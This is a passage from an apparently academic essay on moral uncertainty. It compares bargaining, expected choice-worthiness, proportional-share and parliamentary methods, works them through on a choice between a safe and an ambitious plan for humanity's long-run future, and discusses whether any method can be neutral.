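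The worst case is open to manipulation. Suppose we add a horrific future worth −10 on T1 and 0 on T2. Nobody would choose it, because B is better on both theories, but it lowers T1's disagreement value to −10. The differences between A, B and C are now small compared with T1's gain from avoiding the horrific future. The Nash solution is therefore C for certain, even though C is the worst of the three original options on T1, which still has 80 per cent of the credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid such results by taking the worst case only over options that no alternative beats on every theory. They add that one could repair variance voting in the same way, by measuring each theory's spread over those options alone, so this gives bargaining no advantage.

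The Nash rule can also be fanatical, because a theory with little credence can prevail when it has little to lose from disagreement, even if its stakes are not large. Suppose T1 has 99 per cent of the credence and ranks option A 1 unit above option B, and B 1,000 units above the disagreement point. T2 has 1 per cent, ranks B above A, and ranks the disagreement point no lower than A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula implies that B wins if the ratio of T2's credence to T1's exceeds 1/1,000. Here the ratio is 1/99, so B wins despite T2's low credence. If failure to agree meant extinction, a view on which extinction is no great loss could gain this kind of advantage over views on which it would be a catastrophe.

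### One bargain or several

The result also depends on how many decisions a single bargain covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Each cell gives the value on total utilitarianism first, then the value on the common-sense theory.

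| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as a single decision and takes the worst undominated case as the disagreement point, she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on both theories. This follows each theory on the issue where its stakes are higher. If she takes the decisions separately, under the same rule she should toss a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories.

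Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. As with the moral parliament, settling every decision at once is impractical, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. MEC avoids the problem when the theories treat the issues as separable, because the best choice on each issue is then part of the best combination.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that the right grouping is whatever the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions together, so she should, but no human being could settle on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This answer is sensible for Jenny but less helpful for a society, because what a society can decide at once depends on its institutions, and whoever designs them would choose which issues can be traded between views.

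In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of the small-worlds problem and the equivalence between splitting and gambling. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open whether bargaining is better than a version of MEC that normalizes theories by their structure.

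### Shares in proportion to credence

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* begins with a donor who has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations. Many people think she should divide her money 60–40. MEC hardly ever recommends this. If, by each theory's own standards, its favourite cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other, and both theories measure good in the same units, then under MEC she should give everything to global health.

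The Nash rule permits the 60–40 split if both theories value money in direct proportion, but not if one is averse to risk. Suppose that on the health theory, value rises with the square root of health's share. Lloyd shows that with a random dictator as the disagreement point, health then gets only half the money. With the worst case as the disagreement point, it would get about 43 per cent. A cautious bargainer accepts less to avoid a gamble, and Lloyd sees no reason why a moral theory's attitude to risk should reduce the resources it receives.

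Lloyd instead imagines an agent for each theory who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts about how to use them, and the decision-maker should do whatever their actions add up to. This fixes the disagreement point, because an agent who makes no deal just spends its own share.

Under proportional division, a theory on which the stakes are higher gets no larger share. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a donor who has almost no credence in a religion on which saving a soul matters incomparably more than saving a life. Under MEC, she should fund conversions, whereas under proportional division the religion's agent controls only a trivial part of her budget. The drawback is that real differences in stakes are ignored too. Lloyd accepts that making a theory's stakes a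 hundred times larger would change nothing, and defends this by denying that stakes are ever comparable between theories.

Spending the shares separately can be wasteful, so the agents need to be able to make deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If one half of her savings pays for fertility treatment and the other half for contraception, the effects cancel out. Both theories also attach some value to malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Their illustrative values are

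Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Separate spending gives f = c = 0.5 and is worth 0 under both theories. Putting everything into nets is worth 3 under both and is the Nash solution when separate spending is the disagreement point.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the simpler form of the Nash product, without credences as exponents, because the credences have already determined the shares. That form is not clone-independent. If two agents have one unit of gain to divide between their theories, they divide it equally, but if one theory counts as two identical copies, its gain enters the product twice and it gets two thirds. Lloyd's own theory instead chooses the deal that makes the least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible. It measures an agent's satisfaction with a deal by the proportion of possible deals that the agent ranks no higher than that deal.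 This rule can handle theories that only rank options or that reject expected value, but it depends on how one counts deals, much as the Borda rule depends on how one counts options.

Some choices cannot be divided. A society cannot both reveal its location to other civilizations and keep it secret. For such cases, Lloyd gives each agent a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory, and the agents may make contracts before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this proposal and a variant in which, as in the moral parliament, the draw never takes place and the option most likely to win is chosen. One of them finds it plausible that a 10 per cent credence that one should push a man in front of a trolley could justify a 10 per cent chance of pushing him, while another finds this wildly unattractive.

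### Who would be content with a share

A society could apply this approach to its long-run future by dividing the 20 billion galaxies within reach among the views its members hold. It would give equal shares to views with equal credence, without comparing their stakes. But an equal share is worth much more on some views than on others.

Views with steeply diminishing returns do best when the future is divided into shares. On a bounded view with a low limit, a 10 per cent share achieves almost all the possible value. If value rises with the square root of resources, 10 per cent of the galaxies achieves about 32 per cent of the best possible value. On a linear view, it achieves 10 per cent. Supporters of a linear view would therefore need almost all the galaxies to reach a eutopia by their own standard, so the supporters of two linear views with different aims cannot both reach one.

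Other people would object to what happens in the shares they do not control. Suppose one group values a flourishing galaxy at 1 and a galaxy that permits cruelty to animals at −20. If the group controls 90 per cent of the galaxies and the remaining 10 per cent permit cruelty, the average value per galaxy is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than an empty universe. Anti-natalists would similarly object to others having children, as would anyone who believes that certain acts are wrong whoever commits them to those acts. Nozick set such objections aside in his framework, and they also go unaddressed when the galaxies are divided, unless the objectors can trade some of their own share for concessions.

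A share may also be nearly useless to people whose views concern the future as a whole. Someone may believe that humanity should remain a single community, that the universe should stay wild, or that no group should be much better off than another. On the first view, dividing the galaxies is itself a loss. An egalitarian could make everyone within her own share equally well off and still regard inequality between her share and others as unjust.

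The division would also have to be revisable, because credences change. Lloyd holds that nobody should be bound by their past credences, so if a view loses support, its share should shrink, and the agents should keep only the contracts they would have made given current credences and evidence. This works well for an imaginary market in one person's head. In a society, people who had settled a galaxy would not readily give it up just because opinion elsewhere had shifted. But if they could keep it permanently, the division would preserve the credences of the generation that made it.

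People might even oppose moral reflection to protect their shares. Plant raises this problem for a philanthropist who has 60 per cent credence in one theory and expects further study to reduce it to 50. The imaginary agent representing that theory would seem to have good reason to keep her from studying. Lloyd answers that each agent is certain its own theory is true, so it would expect an infallible oracle to agree with it and would be willing to pay for the oracle's advice. Real people who could see their support falling might be less confident that reflection would favour them.

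### Moral trade and threats

Trade could make a division much better for everyone. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own moral standards. In their main example, most people have common-sense ideals that a single galaxy could satisfy, and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy, both groups get close to the best future they could have hoped for. Views may also differ over which natural resources matter, how soon they need them and how much risk to accept, and each difference creates an opportunity for trade.

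The same resources can also serve more than one view. A group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members have plenty of both. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fewer opportunities like this between linear views, because each view is likely to have a very specific best use of resources. People with similar views may have even less to gain from each other. Two people who both value worship but worship different gods have little to trade, whereas either of them could trade well with an environmentalist.

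The timing of a bargain affects its result too. Many people want ordinary comforts first and would put any further wealth into something they value without limit. If they bargained today, they might get most of what they want using few resources. Once they were very rich, only the unlimited wants would remain, and these are much harder to satisfy. The result also depends on how much power each party has and what would happen without an agreement.

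Threats could destroy the gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

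On many views, carrying out just a few threats would ruin the future. If resources used to cause suffering do 100 times as much harm as the same resources could do good, then using 1 per cent of them to carry out threats more than cancels the good done with the other 99 per cent. The danger is also serious on views that limit the value of good things and count bad things separately, because once the good reaches its limit, nothing can make up for additional suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, a mostly great future is likely only on bounded views that weigh good and bad together and do not give bad things much more weight. If people could prevent threats, trade would fall short mainly on linear views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

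Because the agents are imaginary, a method can stipulate that they don't make threats. In Lloyd's theory, an agent who makes no deal uses its share as its own moral theory recommends, so it can't harm others just to extract a concession. But it may sincerely use its share in ways that others consider terrible. The anti-natalist agent funds contraception because its theory recommends doing so, and the utilitarian agent still has to make a deal with it.

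Plant mentions the cruder danger that the agent with the larger share might overpower the other. He expects this to be rare, because the overpowered agent can later refuse to cooperate. But that threat deters the stronger agent only if the weaker one will have something to offer in later decisions, and a choice that settles the long-run future may leave no such decisions.

### Goods that everyone values a little

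Linear views may gain much more from pooling their resources than from trading. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1. If they act separately, each person chooses simulations and gets 1,000, but if they all produce the shared good, each gets 1,000,000.

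The same reasoning applies to a division among linear views. If supporters of a view control a fraction s of the resources, pooling everything is better for them when the shared good is worth more than s times as much as their favourite use. Supporters with a 10 per cent share gain if the shared good is worth more than a tenth as much as their favourite use, but those with a 90 per cent share gain only if it is worth more than nine tenths as much. Supporters of small views therefore have the most to gain from pooling, while those of a dominant view have little reason to join. If two linear views have equal shares, a trade can at most double what each achieves, even if their supporters find a use of resources that is ideal for both.

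Pooling is vulnerable to free-riding. In the society of a million, someone who keeps making simulations while everyone else contributes gets 1,000,999, slightly more than they would get by contributing. Imaginary agents can bind themselves by contract, but a real society needs some way to make people contribute. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would be enough, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent, because people might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good. It therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. People who place no value on those goods would pay these taxes too.

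People will not necessarily pool their resources for what is most widely valued. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to her own nation 100 times as much as a good that all humanity shares. If her nation has 1 billion people and the world has 10 billion, she gains ten times as much by pooling with her compatriots as by pooling with everyone. A group might also pool its resources for something that others consider worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And if only humans take part, they may favour the wellbeing of minds like their own, even if other kinds of mind could flourish more with the same resources.

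## One choice between two futures under each method

*No Easy Eutopia* contains a choice between two plans for the long-run future, and the choice is simple enough to work through under every method. The moral views, credences and probabilities stay the same throughout, so any difference between the verdicts comes from the method.

### The views and the options

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her credence equally between three forms of utilitarianism. The unbounded view sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The second view limits both, and the third limits only how good a future can be.

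The comparison includes the best feasible future, extinction, the worst feasible future and a "common-sense utopia". In this utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and animals suffer very little. On the unbounded view, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future, because it fills only one solar system.

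| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

These figures are illustrative. The 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive amount, and the −10,000 for anything far below −1,000. The agent must choose between a safe option and an ambitious one.

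| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill report how three methods judge these options. The sums below are not theirs. They treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, which gives these expected values:

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
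|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

The ambitious option is much better on the unbounded view and slightly worse on the view with two limits. It is far worse than extinction on the view with only an upper limit, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst future lowers its expected value by 1,000.

### Counting the views on each side

Both bounded views favour the safe option, so two thirds of her credence supports it. It therefore wins under My Favourite Option, under the Borda rule, and under MEC if she normalizes by range or variance over these two options alone. My Favourite Theory gives no answer, because the three views have equal credence. It would require the ambitious option if she became slightly more confident in the unbounded view, or the safe option if she counted the bounded views as two versions of one theory.

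In a moral parliament where delegates don't compromise, the safe option has a two-thirds chance of being chosen if each option's chance is proportional to its votes, and it wins outright if the option with the most votes prevails. However, Newberry and Ord let delegates propose new options and bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide. A delegate could, for example, propose a plan with a 40 per cent chance of eutopia, a 40 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 20 per cent chance of extinction.

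| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery if there is no deal | 0.23 | 0.71 | −332.6 |
| Compromise plan | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The compromise is better than the lottery on all three views. If the delegates reach a deal that they could not improve for everyone, the compromise gets at least 52 per cent of the votes and wins. Yet two thirds of the delegates think the safe option is better than the compromise. If they had known that the option with the most votes would win, they could have voted for the safe one.

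The Nash bargaining rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply to moral theories can give any verdict in this case, depending on which disagreement point is chosen.

| If bargaining fails | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Each view gets the worse of its two options | Two chances in three of the safe option |
| A random view decides | Two chances in three of the safe option |
| Humanity goes extinct | The safe option for certain |
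| The worst feasible future comes about | The ambitious option for certain |

If failure to agree means extinction, then under the view with only an upper limit, any deal with even a 0.1 per cent chance of the ambitious option is worse than no deal, which rules out almost every lottery. If it means the worst feasible future, both options are enormous improvements under that view, and the rule compares proportional changes in the gains. Moving from the safe option to the ambitious one then reduces the gain by about 10 per cent under each bounded view but raises it by 52 per cent under the unbounded view, so the rule favours the ambitious option.

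### Giving two futures the same values on every view

The simplest way to apply MEC is to use the numbers in the table of views unchanged, which assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. The safe option then averages 0.53 and the ambitious option about −333, so MEC favors the safe option. It would do so even without a figure as extreme as −10,000, because on the view with only an upper limit, dystopia needs to be only about three times as bad as eutopia is good for the safe option to win.

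Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this way of matching the views arbitrary, because one could just as well match them at another pair of futures. The table below shows the safe option's lead over the ambitious one when different pairs are given the same values on every view. A negative number means the ambitious option is ahead.

| Futures with the same values on every view | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
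|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and best | −0.55 | 0.17 | 1,000.07 | 333 |
| Worst and best | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Worst and extinction | −0.55 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

Matching the worst and best futures across views is a form of range normalization. It divides the values on the view with only an upper limit by 10,001 and those on the other views by 2. The loss of 1,000 shrinks to a tenth of a unit, and the ambitious option wins narrowly. The view on which dystopia is worst therefore loses most of its influence, because dystopia's very low value makes the divisor so large.

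The assumption about extinction and the best future is easy to make without noticing. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, Carl Shulman argued that worlds where a near-best future is easy to reach matter far more than worlds where it is very hard. MacAskill agreed for cases where success is easy because people converge on the best views, but not for cases where it is easy because value is bounded, since that requires comparing stakes between moral views. The comparison looks natural when every future is described as a percentage of the best one, but he called this "just an artifact of the notation".

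Another commenter asked whether anything important happens above the 99.99th percentile, where Moorhouse and MacAskill place the best feasible future. On an extreme enough view, most of the possible value might lie above that point, and setting the value there to 1 would then poorly reflect how much is at stake on that view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods in the table because, under each one, the influence of the unbounded view depends on how large the universe turns out to be.

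### Giving every view the same variance

Moorhouse and MacAskill report that variance normalization with a fixed prior makes the safe option only slightly more attractive than the other. They chose some numbers to get this result and invite readers to change them.

The results depend heavily on the prior. Here they are for three simple priors over the four futures, with the lead measured in standard deviations.

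| Best | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | Ambitious option ahead by 0.10 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | Safe option ahead by 0.08 |
| 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% | Ambitious option ahead by 0.83 |

Reducing the worst future's prior probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the standard deviation on the view with only an upper limit from about 3,000 to about 1,000. A loss of 1,000 is then a whole standard deviation instead of a third of one, which is enough to put the safe option ahead. Making the best future rare as well helps the ambitious option, because it shrinks the standard deviation on the unbounded view and so magnifies that option's advantage there. If the worst future has a prior probability of 2 per cent and the others are equally likely, the options almost tie. None of these priors is obviously unreasonable.

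### A chain of pairwise comparisons

The other approach that Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously compares the views two at a time. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, similarly looks for classes of theories with enough principles in common to support a comparison. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further by chaining comparisons, using a third view to connect two that they do not compare directly.

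Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit. On both, twice as much suffering is always twice as bad. The two views therefore agree about every choice in which only bad things are at stake, and it seems natural to assume that suffering is equally bad on both. To support this assumption, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine lowering the upper limit further and further, so that the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. They find it plausible that ordinary utilitarianism and negative utilitarianism agree about how bad suffering is and disagree only about whether happiness matters too.

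They then compare the two bounded views, which agree about every choice between futures better than extinction. Any reason for setting the upper limit at a particular point also applies equally to both, so the gap between extinction and the best future should be the same size on both. Together, the two comparisons put all three views on one scale. In this example, one must multiply the unbounded view's values by 10,000 to make the worst future equally bad on that view and on the view with only an upper limit.

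| | Unbounded | Bounded above only | Bounded above and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1 |
| Safe option | 501 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious option | 6,000 | −999.3 | 0.6 |

The ambitious option now averages 1,667 and the safe option 167. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise report that this approach makes the ambitious option far more attractive. The ambitious option stays ahead if the multiplier of 10,000 is replaced with any number above 1, both here and in the value of the worst future.

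The chain greatly reduces the credence the unbounded view needs to prevail. If the agent divides the rest of her credence equally between the bounded views, the ambitious option wins whenever she has more than about 8 per cent credence in the unbounded view. When extinction and the best future have the same values on every view, she needs more than 99.8 per cent credence in it.

The chain also changes when she should risk extinction for a chance of the best future. With the original numbers, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. On the chain's scale, it is only as good as a 0.026 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise.

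Each comparison in the chain is reasonable by itself, but the example allows a third comparison that conflicts with them. The unbounded view and the view with two limits both assign 1 to the best future, 0 to extinction and −1 to the worst future, so they agree about every gamble among those three futures. If such agreement is a good reason to match two views, one should match these two directly, at a rate of one to one instead of 10,000 to one.

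Any two of the three comparisons are enough to fix a scale. If we match the unbounded view directly with the view that has two limits and keep the comparison between the bounded views, the safe option wins by 333. If we keep the comparison about suffering instead, the ambitious option wins by 0.09. Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that the direct match rests on a coincidence in the illustrative numbers, while the other two comparisons rest on shared reasons. That is a good reply, but it means formal agreement between views is not enough, and someone must judge which agreements reflect a shared reason.

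### Why unbounded views loom larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance and pairwise comparison the most plausible approaches. Under both, the gap in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. They cautiously conclude that unbounded views should account for most of the difference in overall value, at least when every option is better than extinction. In this sense, they write, the "fairest" ways of weighing bounded and unbounded views are fussy.

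The restriction to options better than extinction matters here because the ambitious option does not meet it. That option is much worse than extinction on the view with only an upper limit. On the chain's scale, the stakes are 1,000 on that view and about 5,500 on the unbounded view. A larger risk of dystopia would therefore change the result. With a 40 per cent chance of dystopia and a 40 per cent chance of eutopia, the ambitious option would average about −1,333 on the chain's scale, and the safe option would win easily.

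Their footnote gives the counter-argument that unbounded views should have most of their influence in worlds with far more potential value than ours. If so, the unbounded view would have almost no weight in this calculation. Both remaining views favour the safe option, so it would win whatever the exchange rate between them.

### How much the disagreement proves

To determine what she should do, the agent needs a method as well as her credences, her three views and the probabilities. She often also needs a further input, such as a prior or a disagreement point. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly note that some approaches are sensitive to extremes of both good and bad, others mainly to extremes of bad, and that plausible approaches differ on which option is best.

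Some of these verdicts may be better supported than others. A method can be wrong, just as a moral view can, and if it is, its disagreement with better methods is no reason to doubt them. Gustafsson extends his objection about plans that are worse on every theory to My Favourite Option and the Borda rule, and a parliament that makes decisions one at a time has a similar defect. If these objections succeed, the two-to-one majority of methods favouring the safe option supports it much less than their number suggests.

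The example also exaggerates how often the methods disagree, because the ambitious option combines a large chance of the best future with a substantial risk of the worst. If the 10 per cent chance of dystopia were instead an extra chance of extinction, the ambitious option would be worth 0.7 on every view. It would then win under the pairwise chain, all three ways of matching two futures, and variance normalization with any of the three priors above. The safe option would still win under every rule that counts only how much credence favours each option. The methods would then disagree only about whether a large gain on one view can outweigh a small loss on two others.

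Someone who accepts both Gustafsson's objection and the objection about the size of the universe can also rule out most of the methods in the original case. That leaves pairwise comparison and variance calculated from a fixed prior, which avoids Gustafsson's objection. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, one of these strongly favours the ambitious option and the other slightly favours the safe one.

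## Whether the choice of method can itself be neutral

When the methods disagree, somebody has to choose between them, much as the founders of a state choose a constitution. Newberry and Ord compare the methods to voting systems, which shows what the founders would have to settle. If the largest party rules, as under My Favourite Theory, somebody must first decide which delegates form a party. Approval voting and range voting, the counterparts of My Favourite Option and MEC, need a ban on deals and tactical votes. Different ways of comparing stakes correspond to different scoring rules, such as requiring delegates to report honest scores on a common scale or to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1. Political theorists have proved that every voting system has at least one important defect.

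Suppose a society must decide whether to settle many stars, settle a few, or stay home. It divides its credence among a growth view, a wildness view that other worlds should be left alone, and a unity view that humanity should remain one community.

| | Growth (credence 0.4) | Wildness (credence 0.3) | Unity (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle many | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle a few | 8 | 8 | 8 |
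| Stay | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the three options wins under some method.

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, wildness and unity counted separately | Settle many |
| My Favourite Theory, wildness and unity counted as one view | Stay |
| My Favourite Option | Stay |
| MEC with these scores | Settle a few |
| MEC with the growth scores multiplied by 10 | Settle many |
| Nash bargaining, where failure means a lottery between the views' favourites | Settle a few |
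| Nash bargaining, where failure means nobody leaves | Stay |

### The argument that no method is neutral

The case against neutrality runs as follows:

1. Anyone who specifies a method must settle how far stakes count, how to divide the theories and what happens without agreement.
2. Different answers to these questions sometimes lead to different choices.
3. Moral theories disagree about which of those choices is better.
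4. So any method makes some theories less successful than they would be under another available method.
5. A method that does this is not neutral in effect.
6. So no method is neutral in effect.

The example supports the second and third premises. The first premise is slightly too strong, since MEC needs no rule for failed agreements and gives the same result however one splits a fixed credence. But the argument needs only one disputed matter.

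A defender could question the fifth premise, because it compares each method with its rivals. The baseline could instead be influence in proportion to credence, which a lottery between the best options on each view seems to provide. But in the example, this lottery is worth only 4 on the growth view and 6 on the other two, while settling a few stars is worth 8 on all three. Strictly proportional influence can therefore give a result that is worse than another option on every view.

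Any decision disappoints somebody, but this conclusion matters because people can often foresee which views will lose. They can expect MEC to favour views with high stakes, and My Favourite Theory to favour doctrines that have not split into variants. Even a rule for ties can have a lasting effect. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) gives the example of John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he could follow either whenever he liked, he might sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman prevent this by ruling out whichever of the tied theories he violated most recently. Under that rule, a society split evenly between two views would keep following whichever one it followed first.

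Some methods can still be defended on neutral grounds. One can defend MEC by analogy with decisions under factual uncertainty, or My Favourite Option as a way to minimize the chance of acting wrongly, without judging any of the three views. Reversing the positions is one way to test whether such a defence is sincere. A supporter of growth who recommends MEC because stakes matter should still recommend it if the stakes were higher on the wildness view.

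Neutral reasons are harder to find for the details. In the example, MEC favours settling many stars if the multiplier on the growth scores is above 6, and staying if it is below 0.375. Choosing the multiplier requires a judgement about how much is at stake if the growth view is true. A society could choose it for convenience instead, but its future would then depend on an arbitrary number.

### Rules for choosing rules

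A society unsure which method is right could use one of the methods to choose among them. Suppose it considers the version of My Favourite Theory that leads to settling many stars, My Favourite Option, and MEC with the original scores. If each view ranks these methods by their results, My Favourite Theory comes first on the growth view, which has the most credence. My Favourite Option comes first on views that together have 60 per cent of the credence, and MEC has the highest expected score. Using any of the three therefore leads back to that same method, and the society is no closer to a decision.

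People could judge the methods by arguments about rationality instead of by results, but they may be unsure of those arguments too. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* describes the resulting problem for an imagined agent with unlimited powers of reasoning. Suppose a rule can make a choice permissible for her only if she has dealt with her doubts about the rule. If she has some credence in a rival rule that forbids the choice, she needs a higher rule for handling that doubt. A reasonable agent has some doubt at every level, so no choice would ever be permissible. Tarsney considers this unacceptable and concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it.

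MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone faces an infinite regress. A person can be uncertain at any one level without being uncertain at all of them, and human beings cannot think about infinitely many levels. They sketch a rule on which a person moves up the levels until they reach a theory they are not uncertain about, perhaps because they have never considered it, and then follows that theory. They admit that the rule gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level. The rule also suits individuals better than societies, where opponents can dispute each new level.

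Andrew Sepielli, whose work Tarsney discusses, distinguishes doubt that people feel while deliberating from doubt they have only in the sense that they would not bet their lives on a claim. He has only the second kind of doubt about the strings of a guitar, so he can play a chord without hesitating. But he concedes that this explains how people manage to act and leaves open whether they act recklessly. A divided society cannot overlook its doubts in this way, because its members voice them.

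Another hope is that verdicts converge at higher levels. Suppose an option is worth 12 on one theory and 0 on another, and the agent has equal credence in both. She is also evenly divided between two methods. One scores the option at its expected value, 6. The other averages the expected value with the worst case, which gives 3. If she applies both methods to these two results, she gets 4.5 and 3.75. Applying them again gives about 4.13 and 3.94. With further rounds, both scores approach 4, although she never becomes certain of either method.

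According to Tarsney, a proof guarantees convergence under strong assumptions. The agent must consider finitely many rules at each level, and all of them must score every option on a shared scale. The rules must also compromise, which means that whenever the scores from the level below differ, the new score lies strictly between the lowest and the highest. My Favourite Theory and rules that consider only the worst case do not compromise. If the agent has 99 per cent credence in expected value and 1 per cent in the worst-case rule at every level, each further level lowers the expected score by 1 per cent, from 6 towards 0. The rule in which she has only 1 per cent credence therefore determines the result.

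Verdicts can also alternate forever, as in a case from MacAskill's doctoral thesis. An agent has 18/23 credence that option B is better than option A by 1, and 5/23 that A is better by 4. She also has 18/23 credence in MEC and 5/23 in a rule that takes square roots before averaging. MEC puts A ahead by 2/23, and the square-root rule puts B ahead by 8/23. If she may multiply both leads by the same number, this is the original problem with A and B swapped, so the verdict reverses at every level.

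Tarsney would end the regress by fixing a single rule, the enkratic principle, which requires people to respond appropriately to their beliefs about their reasons. He uses MEC as an example of what the full principle might require. On this account, what a person rationally ought to do depends on her moral beliefs but not on her beliefs about rationality, so if the principle requires MEC, even someone certain of My Favourite Theory should follow MEC.

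Stopping here is coherent, but the regress argument does not show which rule to fix. Tarsney takes no stand on whether MEC is the right one, and leans towards a rule based on stochastic dominance. In the example, people who want to stay and believe in My Favourite Option could agree that some rule applies to everyone and insist that it is theirs. They could not object to MEC merely because it would apply to people who reject it, since any general rule would. MacAskill and colleagues note that even "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who disagree with it.

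The problem also affects the design of AI systems that make moral decisions about people who disagree. *The AI-design regress* (2025) argues that designers should avoid arbitrary choices, but that existing proposals for where to stop the regress are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) describes a related choice between treating disagreement as evidence about the moral truth and seeking a political solution to it. Robinson argues that people can defend either approach by appeal to procedural justice, closeness to the truth or mutual acceptance, so designers take a moral risk whichever they adopt.

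### Following the true theory

Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Hedden reject the search for a rule about moral uncertainty. They are known as externalists because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on that person's beliefs about morality.

Hedden accepts that factual beliefs matter. Someone who gives a friend rat poison, reasonably believing it is a painkiller, could not have known better and is not to blame. Moral truths may be different, because if people can know them by reflection alone, nobody lacks access to them in the same way. Moral ignorance may also be no excuse. Harman's example is protesters who shout at women outside abortion clinics. Assuming that abortion is permissible and the shouting is wrong, the protesters seem blameworthy even if they formed their beliefs responsibly. Hedden adds that a good person cares about honesty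 and other people's welfare, whereas someone who hedges between theories seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both, since learning that an act is wrong should change what she cares about.

Tarsney thinks a case from Podgorski is almost decisive against the externalists. An agent has equal credence in two theories and can choose a safe plan worth 0 on both. A risky plan will lead to one of two equally likely futures. The first future is worth 1 on the first theory and −2 on the second, and the second future reverses these values. The risky plan therefore has an expected value of −0.5 on each theory, so externalists must recommend the safe plan whichever theory is true. But suppose the agent knows that the first future will happen if the first theory is true, and the second future if the second theory is true. The risky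 plan is then certain to be worth 1 on the true theory, but externalists still tell her to choose the safe plan, which she correctly believes is worse.

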